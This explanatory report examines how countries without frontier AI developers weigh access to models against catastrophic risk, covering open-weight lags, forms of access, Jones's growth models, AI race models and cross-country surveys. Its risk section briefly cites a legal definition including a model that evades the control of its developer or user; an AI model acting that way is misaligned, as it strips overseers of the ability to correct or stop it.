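# How countries behind the AI frontier weigh access to AI against catastrophic risk

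## Which countries trail the AI frontier, and what they are weighing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading ones, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Every other government depends on foreign firms for the best models. Each must decide how hard to press for access to them and how much weight to give warnings, many from those same firms, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

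Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that many of the governments they studied consider getting a fair share of AI's benefits more pressing than the risks. They note that much domestic AI policy in these jurisdictions aims to secure that share through computing power, skills, local-language models and industrial strategy.

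### The distance to the frontier

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index came from the United States. The research group Epoch AI compiles the index as an overall measure of what models can do. A seven-month lag on the index means that a model released today scores about as well as the best model of seven months ago.

For a country with no leading developer, the most important lag is how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models and run them without the developer's permission or servers. The strongest are Chinese. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, measured one of them in the spring. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cybersecurity tasks, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects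 further measurements, and another newsletter, Interconnects, offered a rough judgement after the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| Who | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, overall | about 8 months |
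| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, in Import AI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Interconnects | after Kimi K3 | Open-weight and closed models, or Chinese and American ones | 3 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, visual reasoning | about 7 months |
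| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The figures differ because the tests differ, and the two overall estimates from spring 2026 differ by four months. Still, the gap probably narrowed during the year. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 then unsettled American officials who, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). That result covers only one index and one American model, and the longer lags in cybersecurity and visual reasoning may well persist. All these comparisons are limited to models that outsiders can test. Developers use new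 models internally before releasing them, so the true gap is somewhat larger.

### Five kinds of trailing country

Schwab and colleagues call many of the countries behind the frontier "AI middle powers". They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some control over how people use models and what developers must demonstrate. Without a frontier developer, it cannot regulate models as companies create them, and it has to govern models from companies it can neither license nor tax. Their sample of twenty includes the European Union, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

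They count a jurisdiction as a host only if a developer headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold they take from California law. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but both companies fall below the threshold on outside estimates. The threshold is a rough proxy for capability. OpenAI is not a trailing developer, yet its GPT-5 also falls below the threshold on Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵, which Epoch AI labels speculative. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 models from DeepSeek and Moonshot are less than a tenth of that.

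China is unusual among trailing countries because it is only months behind and supplies AI to others. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, which has sped up the use of Chinese AI abroad. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

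The rich economies without a frontier lab include the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Britain. They have money and universities, and several supply things that American firms cannot do without. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography machines, memory chips and semiconductor materials. But they lack the scale of the United States and China. By a South Korean ministry's count, which Brookings cites, the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Britain is in this group despite having produced a leading lab, DeepMind, because Google bought the London company in 2014. Several of these governments now pursue sovereign AI, meaning enough national control over models, data or computing that no foreign state or company can withdraw them. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that in June 2026 the EU published a Technological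 Sovereignty Package and Canada made a "sovereign AI foundation" a priority. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats full independence as out of reach and recommends partial measures, such as specialising in one part of the supply chain or spreading purchases across suppliers.

Large emerging economies such as India, Brazil and Indonesia have a great many users but much less capital than the United States. India's sovereign AI strategy, which Chatham House puts at $1.25 billion, favours home-grown models and access outside the big cities. American private investment in AI was close to $286 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford figures cited by Brookings. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, but gaps in skills and literacy limit how many can benefit from AI.

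The Gulf states use their cheap energy and investment capital to attract data centres. But the UAE's largest project, Stargate UAE, depends on American partners, including OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The remaining countries are low-income importers, which buy or download AI that others make and mostly lack the market size or regulatory reach to qualify as middle powers. Income is not the only criterion for this grouping. Kenya and Nigeria are in the middle-power sample because they are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers.

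### What access consists of

Capability access is the ability to use advanced AI, and it takes five main forms.

- A paid service, where the model stays on the developer's servers and customers reach it over the internet. This is the quickest form to obtain and the easiest to lose: in June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for all users after a US order barred foreign nationals from them.
- Downloadable weights. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can adapt it and run it on its own machines.
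- Chips and data centres. Noetra, a Japanese venture that develops models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors.
- Early government access, where a developer lets a public body examine a model before release. Britain's institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on this basis in late 2024.
- Technical know-how, the skill to train, adapt and test models. South Korean consortia showed it in the first half of 2026, when four of their models joined Epoch AI's list of notable ones.

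A country can have one form of access to AI and lack another. Chinese labs know how to build near-frontier models but are short of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls them "compute-poor" and reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than two of them, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. The UAE is acquiring buildings and chips but relies on foreign partners for much of the rest. Britain had early access to some American models, but its institute planned to wait for Moonshot to publish Kimi K3's weights, like everyone else. American export law can still apply to a Japanese cluster that uses American processors.

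Governments that ask for "access" to AI may want quite different things. A cheap subscription does little to reassure a country that fears being cut off, and a country without engineers can make little use of a shipment of chips.

### Catastrophic risk and near-term harms

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of very large and hard-to-reverse harm, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) contains a precise legal version. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

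1. given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evaded the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of fifty casualties is low compared with the harms some people warn about, which include human extinction. The law also excludes cases where a model only provides information that people could readily find elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

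Near-term harms come from AI already in use: disinformation, bias, surveillance, fraud and lost jobs. They differ from catastrophic risks in scale and reversibility, rather than in the type of misuse or fault. The International AI Safety Report, as IISD summarises it, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the first two categories include both. Malicious use ranges from ordinary crime to biological weapons, and malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control.

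Near-term harms and catastrophic risks also differ in their evidence and in who can act on them. Near-term harms are documented in records such as the AI Incident Database, which logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Schwab and colleagues. The case for catastrophic risk rests more on tests, trends and argument. A national regulator can often deal with a biased hiring tool by fining the company that uses it, but a model's ability to help make a weapon depends on training decisions in another country.

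### Where the two aims collide

Access and caution conflict most clearly when a developer limits a model to a selected group because it judges general release too dangerous. Whether or not the decision is right, most of the world's governments and firms go without the model. Export controls, a government's legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreigners, have a similar effect. American controls have covered chips and, for a time in 2026, models. A government may cite danger, commercial rivalry or both as grounds for its controls, and buyers cannot easily tell which reason mattered most.

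Proposals to pause frontier AI development would delay benefits for the countries that have so far received the fewest. These countries could catch up if only the leaders stopped, but if everyone stopped, the current ranking would stay the same for as long as the pause lasted.

Open weights sharpen the conflict between access and risk, because any country or attacker that downloads a model gains access that no foreign government can withdraw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes.

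In other settings, the aims of access and safety coincide. A hospital system needs a model that is reliably available and does not give dangerous advice, because either failure hurts patients. Brookings lists hospitals, power grids and railways among the places where reliability, safety and legal control matter more than price. A safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, can also serve both aims, because officials who understand a model are better able to buy it well and spot its dangers. But a model that is dependable in a hospital can still be capable of helping somebody design a pathogen, and the hospital will not detect that by following its purchasing rules.

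### Four explanations for putting access first

A government that presses for access to AI and gives catastrophic risk little weight may be judging its own stakes sensibly. Relative to what it could lose, the country may gain more from AI, or give up more by waiting, than other countries would. A country with few doctors, for example, gains more from a good diagnostic model than one with many. If this explanation is right, governments should be more eager for access where unmet need is greater, and more willing to accept limits when someone compensates them for what they give up.

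According to the influence explanation, officials may take the danger seriously but see no point in restraint, because their country's restraint would hardly change the global risk. New evidence of danger should therefore change their policy on access very little. A change in their leverage should affect it more, for example through a treaty that takes effect only if they join.

The belief explanation is that officials think that catastrophe is unlikely or distant, or that AI is progressing more slowly than the labs say. If so, a serious accident or a striking jump in capability should lead them to adopt more cautious policies, even if their country has gained no new influence over developers.

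The trust explanation is that officials discount warnings because they think the warnings serve the companies or states that issue them. Strong evidence for it would be a government that dismissed a finding when an American lab published it but accepted the same finding when the country's own institute reproduced it. Distrust of a supplier is a separate matter. Chatham House describes growing concern, even among American allies, about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to provide data they store abroad. That concern drives countries towards domestic computing and open models, but a minister could share it fully and still believe every warning about biological weapons.

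These tests are hard to apply. A government that feels powerless may still respond to bad news by strengthening its cyber defences, so the kind of policy that changes matters as much as whether any policy changes. One event can also affect several factors at once. For example, a sudden loss of access makes dependence look riskier and damages trust in the country that caused it. Official statements are only partly helpful, because a minister can more easily tell an international summit "we were not given a say" than "we do not believe you".

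The answer probably varies by group as well. Having little influence is a plausible reason for a low-income importer, whose restraint would change almost nothing at the frontier. It is a poor reason for China, because Chinese companies build models a few months behind the best and publish the weights for anyone to use. The EU is somewhere in between. It has no frontier developer of its own, but large American technology companies have changed their behaviour to keep access to its market.

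## What formal models predict

Some economists think safety is a luxury good, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they grow richer. Their work formalizes the stakes explanation. If they are right, a poor country and a rich one could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how much danger is worth accepting. The influence explanation can be written as a short inequality. Models of races to build a dangerous technology also exist, but they fit only some trailing countries.

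### Safety as a luxury good

In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones modeled economic growth when technologies can save or end lives as well as raise consumption. He found that, under standard assumptions about preferences, the value of life may rise faster than consumption, and a society may come to prefer safety to further growth as it gets richer. This is because each extra dollar adds less to people's wellbeing as they get richer, while a year of life is worth more to them because they can live it more comfortably.

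Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied the idea to AI that could speed up growth but might also cause human extinction. He used a common formula for wellbeing:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

- c is a person's yearly consumption, in units where the present American average of about $40,000 equals 1.
- u(c) is the wellbeing from a year at that consumption, on a scale where being dead equals 0.
- γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. A higher γ means more aversion to risk.
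- ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is above 1, it is also a ceiling that no amount of consumption can lift wellbeing above.

When γ is exactly 1, the logarithm of c replaces the second term. Jones chose ū to match the value American policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years to live, that is about $250,000 a year, or six times average consumption.

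If γ = 1.5, ū must be 8 to match the American figure, and the formula becomes u(c) = 8 − 2/√c. Suppose that AI would permanently double everyone's consumption but might kill them all at the outset. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times u(2c) exceeds u(c), so the highest acceptable risk of death is 1 − u(c)/u(2c). At the American level, u(1) is 6 and u(2) is about 6.59, which gives a limit of 9%. In a country with a quarter of that consumption, u(0.25) is 4 and u(0.5) is about 5.17, which gives a limit of 23%. The formula and γ are the same for both countries. People in the poorer one accept more risk because they gain more from doubling a small amount, not because they are more reckless by temperament.

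The size of the difference depends heavily on γ, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| γ | ū | Acceptable risk at the American level | Acceptable risk at a quarter of it | Consumption at which life has no value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10% | 13% | about $100 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 9% | 23% | $2,500 |
| 2 | 7 | 8% | 40% | about $5,700 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6% | formula fails | about $11,000 |

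The formula breaks down in the last column. With γ = 1.5 and consumption at one sixteenth of the American level, u(c) is 8 − 8 = 0, so being alive is worth no more than being dead, and any gamble looks acceptable. Below that level life has negative value, which is absurd, since people with very little plainly want to live. This matters in practice because Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed nations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same family of formulas and avoids negative values by assuming that consumption stays above a threshold, which can be read as minimum subsistence, but this approach does not cover anyone below the threshold. With γ = 1 the formula does cover the poorest countries, but then rich and poor countries differ much less.

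The prediction therefore depends heavily on how steeply the value of life rises with income. If it rose exactly in proportion, a year of life would be worth six years' consumption everywhere, and rich and poor would accept the same risk for the same percentage gain. In the example with γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about $240,000 at the American consumption level and $20,000 at a quarter of it, so a fourfold rise in consumption raises the value of a year twelvefold. But Jones fitted his curve to a single American figure, so its steepness at lower incomes comes from the choice of γ. Checking it would require data on how much people in poorer countries will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid a risk of death. *Life and Growth* is appropriately cautious in saying that the value of life "may" rise faster than consumption.

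### How long to keep going

Jones's own calculations in *The A.I. Dilemma* concern how long to run a dangerous technology, rather than whether to accept a single doubling. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. It makes sense to continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American v is 6. Jones set g at 10% a year, far above the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, and tried two values of δ that he described as "completely made up".

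With δ at 1% and γ at 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one in three chance of extinction. Raising γ to 2 shortens the best run to four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. With δ at 2%, the best choice is never to start, whatever the value of γ, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than the 10% gain.

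A poorer country would choose differently in that last case. With γ = 1.5 and a quarter of American consumption, v is 2, so the yearly expected loss from the risk is 2% × 2 = 4%. The country would want to continue until v reached 5, when its consumption would have roughly tripled. That would take about 11 years and carry a 20% chance of extinction. Facing the same choice, the richer country would refuse to begin. Jones drew the same inference without the arithmetic, writing that people on low incomes, in the poorest countries or in the United States, would be more willing to take such gambles.

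Better health could matter more than higher consumption. In a second version of the model, Jones treated the extinction risk as a one-off and asked how large it could be before society should refuse the technology. With γ = 2 and growth of 10%, the limit was 4.9%. It rose to 29% if AI also halved the ordinary death rate. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and people can weigh them directly against the risk of dying. This could strengthen the stakes explanation for countries with high mortality. But where people die of illnesses that other countries already treat, they may lack clinics and drugs, which a frontier model would not supply.

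The formula also assumes that the average citizen receives the average gain. If AI doubles national income in the poorer country but most people's consumption rises by only 10%, the risk they should accept under the formula falls from 23% to about 4%, less than half the limit for Americans whose income doubles. A finance minister who judged by national growth would use the 23% figure. Ministers also rarely have average incomes. One who lives at the American average in a country with a quarter of that income has a rich person's reasons for caution, though he or she probably also wants fast growth before the next election. The luxury-good claim therefore applies to governments only to the extent that they act for people on ordinary incomes.

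The model also differs from a trailing country's decision in a more basic way. Jones assumes one planner choosing for everybody, so the benefits and the risk fall on the same people. A country that imports AI faces the risk from foreign labs whether or not it buys anything from them. Even a government unwilling to accept any risk of extinction has good reason to want access, because by refusing it would lose the benefits and leave the danger almost unchanged. The luxury-good claim predicts disagreement over the global pace of development, so a poor country's demand for cheap models, as in some African strategies, is no evidence for it. It would be some evidence if a poor country's government opposed a slowdown that it believed would work.

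### When one country's support matters

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later estimated what a society should pay for protection. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if future generations were given no weight. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) noted that Jones does not specify who would do the spending, and considered the natural case in which each national government spends on behalf of its own citizens. The argument for caution is then much weaker, because each country pays the full cost of its own contribution while most of the protection goes to foreigners.

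The same difficulty arises with a slowdown of frontier AI. A government acting only for its own citizens would back one if

p × r × L > B

- p is the chance that this country's support decides whether the slowdown happens.
- r is the amount by which the slowdown would cut the probability of catastrophe.
- L is what the country would lose in a catastrophe.
- B is the benefit it gives up by supporting the slowdown.

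Consider again a country at a quarter of the American level, where a year of life is worth two years' consumption. If its people have 40 years left to live on average, a catastrophe that killed them all would be a loss equal to 80 years' consumption. Suppose the slowdown would cut the risk by one percentage point and cost the country 3% of a year's consumption in each of two years. The protection is then worth 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 years of consumption, against a cost of 0.06. If the country alone could decide, it should clearly agree to the slowdown. But it cannot, and it should refuse if p is below 0.06/0.8, or 7.5%. For a country at the American level, the loss from a catastrophe is three times as large relative to income, so the threshold is 2.5%.

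A larger population raises L and B in the same proportion, so a country's size affects this result only through p. A low-income importer might have one chance in a thousand of deciding the matter. Even if new evidence showed that the slowdown would cut the risk by ten percentage points, the expected protection would be 0.001 × 0.1 × 80 = 0.008 years of consumption, far short of the cost. In this model, alarming evidence should therefore do little to change the policy of a government with almost no influence.

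Doubt about the danger has much the same effect on the calculation. If officials think the slowdown would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the country needs a 75% chance of being decisive. If they think the cut would be below about 0.075 points, the country should refuse even if its vote were certain to be decisive. Distrust can have the same effect, since most governments get their estimates of r from others. An outsider cannot use the inequality to determine which of these reasons lies behind a refusal.

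The result also depends on when restraint takes effect. The calculation above assumes that the country restrains itself at once, for instance by turning down a data centre, and forgoes the benefits even if no other country follows. A pact could instead take effect only after enough countries joined. If the pact slowed the frontier itself, members and outsiders would both go without new models, so signing would change what a country gave up only in the rare case where its signature was decisive. Then p multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels, leaving r × L > B. In the example this is 0.8 against 0.06, which clearly favours signing. If outsiders kept their access while members gave it up, countries would again be tempted to stay out.

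Official statements can therefore be poor evidence of how a government views the risk. When support has a downside only if it is decisive, a country with a tiny p loses almost nothing by voting either way. Its government might then back a slowdown to please an ally, or oppose one to please a domestic industry, whatever it thinks of the risk.

Influence can change over time, and it does not track wealth closely. Countries that make lithography machines and memory chips have leverage out of proportion to their populations. The EU's market gives it influence, but Schwab and colleagues report that EU requirements could shape how frontier developers reduce risks only if the EU specifies them early enough. The inequality also leaves out diplomacy. A supplier that dislikes the slowdown might punish countries that support it by cutting off their access, which would raise B. A group of small countries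 that voted together could have a sizeable combined p.

### Countries that are themselves in the race

In race models, the players are themselves building the dangerous technology, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The standard reference, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models a race between n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

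A high μ means that talent and resources count for more than corner-cutting. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each chooses s = μ/(e × n), up to the maximum of 1. Safety falls as rivals become more numerous or more hostile. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
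| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The original paper found, surprisingly, that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Who knows what matters a great deal for a laggard, meaning a racer that is behind. If capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ (delta) is its lead over the second team. A distant laggard has no reason to compete, so the leader can be careful, but a close one forces the leader to reduce safety. If teams know only their own capability, the weakest take the greatest risks because they assume they are probably behind.

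Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. Better performance raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a small lead raises that chance. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and an 88% chance when m is 20. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting raises the chance of winning a lot. They also narrowed the earlier result about information. Public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer unless decisiveness is high; in one of their simulations, it makes the race more dangerous once m exceeds about 6.

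Their historical cases illustrate the logic. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing how many it had. American officials thought they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961, when they learned of their mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was public and the gap was small. The first American satellite followed within four months. When everyone knows the gap is wide, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect laggards to hold back. They point to Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These illustrations were chosen to fit the theory, and a sceptic could explain most of them by geography or alliances.

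China's position in AI looks more like the satellite race than the missile race. Outsiders can measure its released models, though not its unreleased ones, and the gap is a matter of months. Under the model's assumptions, this combination is dangerous if small leads are decisive and fairly safe if they are not. Nobody has a good measure of m, the decisiveness of small leads, for AI. Another weakness of the basic model is its assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, each state invested less in safety because it received less of the benefit. AI resembles this version more closely, since a lab in second place still releases its models.

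### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines whether a laggard gives up or cuts corners. Two states start with different levels of technical knowledge and learn more over time. In each period, they can wait or deploy the technology they have. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e (with e between 0 and 1) if it loses the contest, and 0 if it wins.

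The central result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a laggard waits if the rivalry is moderate or its technology is weak. It takes the risk if it strongly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology still has a fair chance of winning. In that case, total risk can fall as the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. A country far behind is harmless, and one that has nearly caught up may be patient. The danger comes from a country between the two, which is capable enough to act rashly but too far behind to win by waiting.

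The model implies that sharing safety research can raise the total risk, because making the technology a little safer can tempt states to use it. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Slightly above that, the laggard holds off, and above about 20% the leader does too. Stafford and colleagues also considered whether middle powers should help a reckless laggard catch up, or help the leader pull away until the laggard gives up. They were wary of both and thought that reducing hostility might work better.

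A newer model allows a country to stop altogether. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. The laggard will join a frontrunner's pause if

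C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

- C is the cost of catastrophe, measured against a safe victory worth 1.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.
- P is the chance that the frontrunner wins if both make the same choice.

With W = 1, σ = 0.2 and a frontrunner that would win 73% of the time, the laggard will pause only if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 1.57 times as bad as victory is good (C > 1.57). The frontrunner will pause at any positive C if the laggard also pauses, and at C above about 0.7 even if the laggard races. When C is between 0.7 and 1.57, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If W falls to 0.7, meaning that the loser keeps 30% of the value of a win, the laggard's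 threshold drops to 0.8. In this model, a believable promise to share the gains can do as much to get a laggard to pause as a large increase in its fear of catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising and a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence for this is weaker than their mathematical argument, and consists largely of open letters, American polls and the safety institutions that governments set up between 2023 and 2025. They acknowledge that their model treats each nation as one rational actor and assumes both have the same view of C. If officials in the trailing country think catastrophe is much less costly or likely than officials in the leading country do, the range in which only the leader stops widens.

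People in an experiment behaved partly as the race models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe one, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Unsafe moves were no rarer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

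Later exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people played unsafely more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. The second pattern is less reliable, since the effect of race position was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The players were also not governments, and the risk in the game fell on the individual player, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both sides. These results are therefore suggestive evidence at best that trailing states become reckless.

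### Why the race models do not fit importers

All these models let every player choose how safely to build AI. Countries that import AI, such as Kenya, don't have that choice because they are not training frontier models. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes states enter the race, and that for many states the best course may be to stay out, as most have done with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) between two players with equal prospects, and lists the absence of smaller states among its limitations.

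An importer is closer to a spectator whose enmity, e, is near zero. It may have a favourite, but it can buy from whoever wins and would suffer in a disaster along with everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that such a country should want few teams, friendly relations between them and a large lead for the front-runner. As a customer, it wants nearly the opposite, since close competition between many suppliers keeps prices low and makes it harder for any one of them to cut it off. A government that welcomes a Chinese challenger to the American labs may be accepting some loss of global safety in return for more secure supply. It has little reason to weigh that loss, because its own purchases hardly alter the race.

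The race models would apply to a coalition of middle powers if it built its own frontier model. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team makes a disaster more likely. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed and less into safety. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off. But they also find that a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some conditions. A coalition of American allies would probably be a mild competitor, because losing to a friend is tolerable. It would compete harder if its members came to believe that the winner would withhold the technology from them.

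Laggards in the race can also bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when technological supremacy is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. China, or a serious coalition, could offer this kind of restraint. A country with no frontier programme could not, so it would have to bargain with something else, such as its market, its minerals or a component that the leaders cannot make themselves.

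## What surveys show about hopes and fears in richer and poorer countries

If safety is a luxury good, people in poorer countries should be more willing to accept danger from AI in return for its benefits. Large surveys mostly find more enthusiasm for AI and more trust in it in emerging economies than in rich ones. But the difference ranges from about 5 percentage points to more than 40, depending on what the pollsters asked and whom they reached, and few of the questions were about catastrophe.

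### How much more hopeful poorer countries are

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). People in emerging economies trusted AI more, used it more and thought its benefits outweighed its risks. They also had more confidence in industry to develop AI in the public interest, and were more likely to consider existing regulation and safeguards adequate. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for age and education, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes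 towards AI*, so the younger populations of poorer countries don't fully explain them.

The pattern was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Low income can't explain all of these, since the two Gulf states are rich. Among the advanced economies, Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia had comparatively high trust and use. The luxury-good argument implies the opposite for Norway and Switzerland, which are among the richest countries in the world.

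Trust in AI can differ widely between regions. In an Ipsos survey described in Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trusted AI, against less than a third in North America and Western Europe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026), which draws on several polls including the Ipsos AI Monitor, reports that Southeast Asia is the most optimistic region and the one that most trusts its own governments to regulate AI. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% of respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). Singapore is far richer than the other three, which suggests that region matters as well as income. This question is a better measure of expected impact than of hope, because respondents may expect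 the change to be bad.

The Pew Research Center found a much smaller difference in nationally representative surveys of 25 countries (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and asked Americans the same question in June. The table gives the results for twelve of the countries, along with the share of people who had heard or read "a lot" about AI. The "no answer" column is 100 minus the three answers, so rounding may put it out by a point or so.

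| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally | Mainly excited | No answer | Heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 47% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 4% | 34% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 41% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 18% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% | 12% |
| South Africa | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% | 30% |
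| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 53% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% | 36% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 21% |

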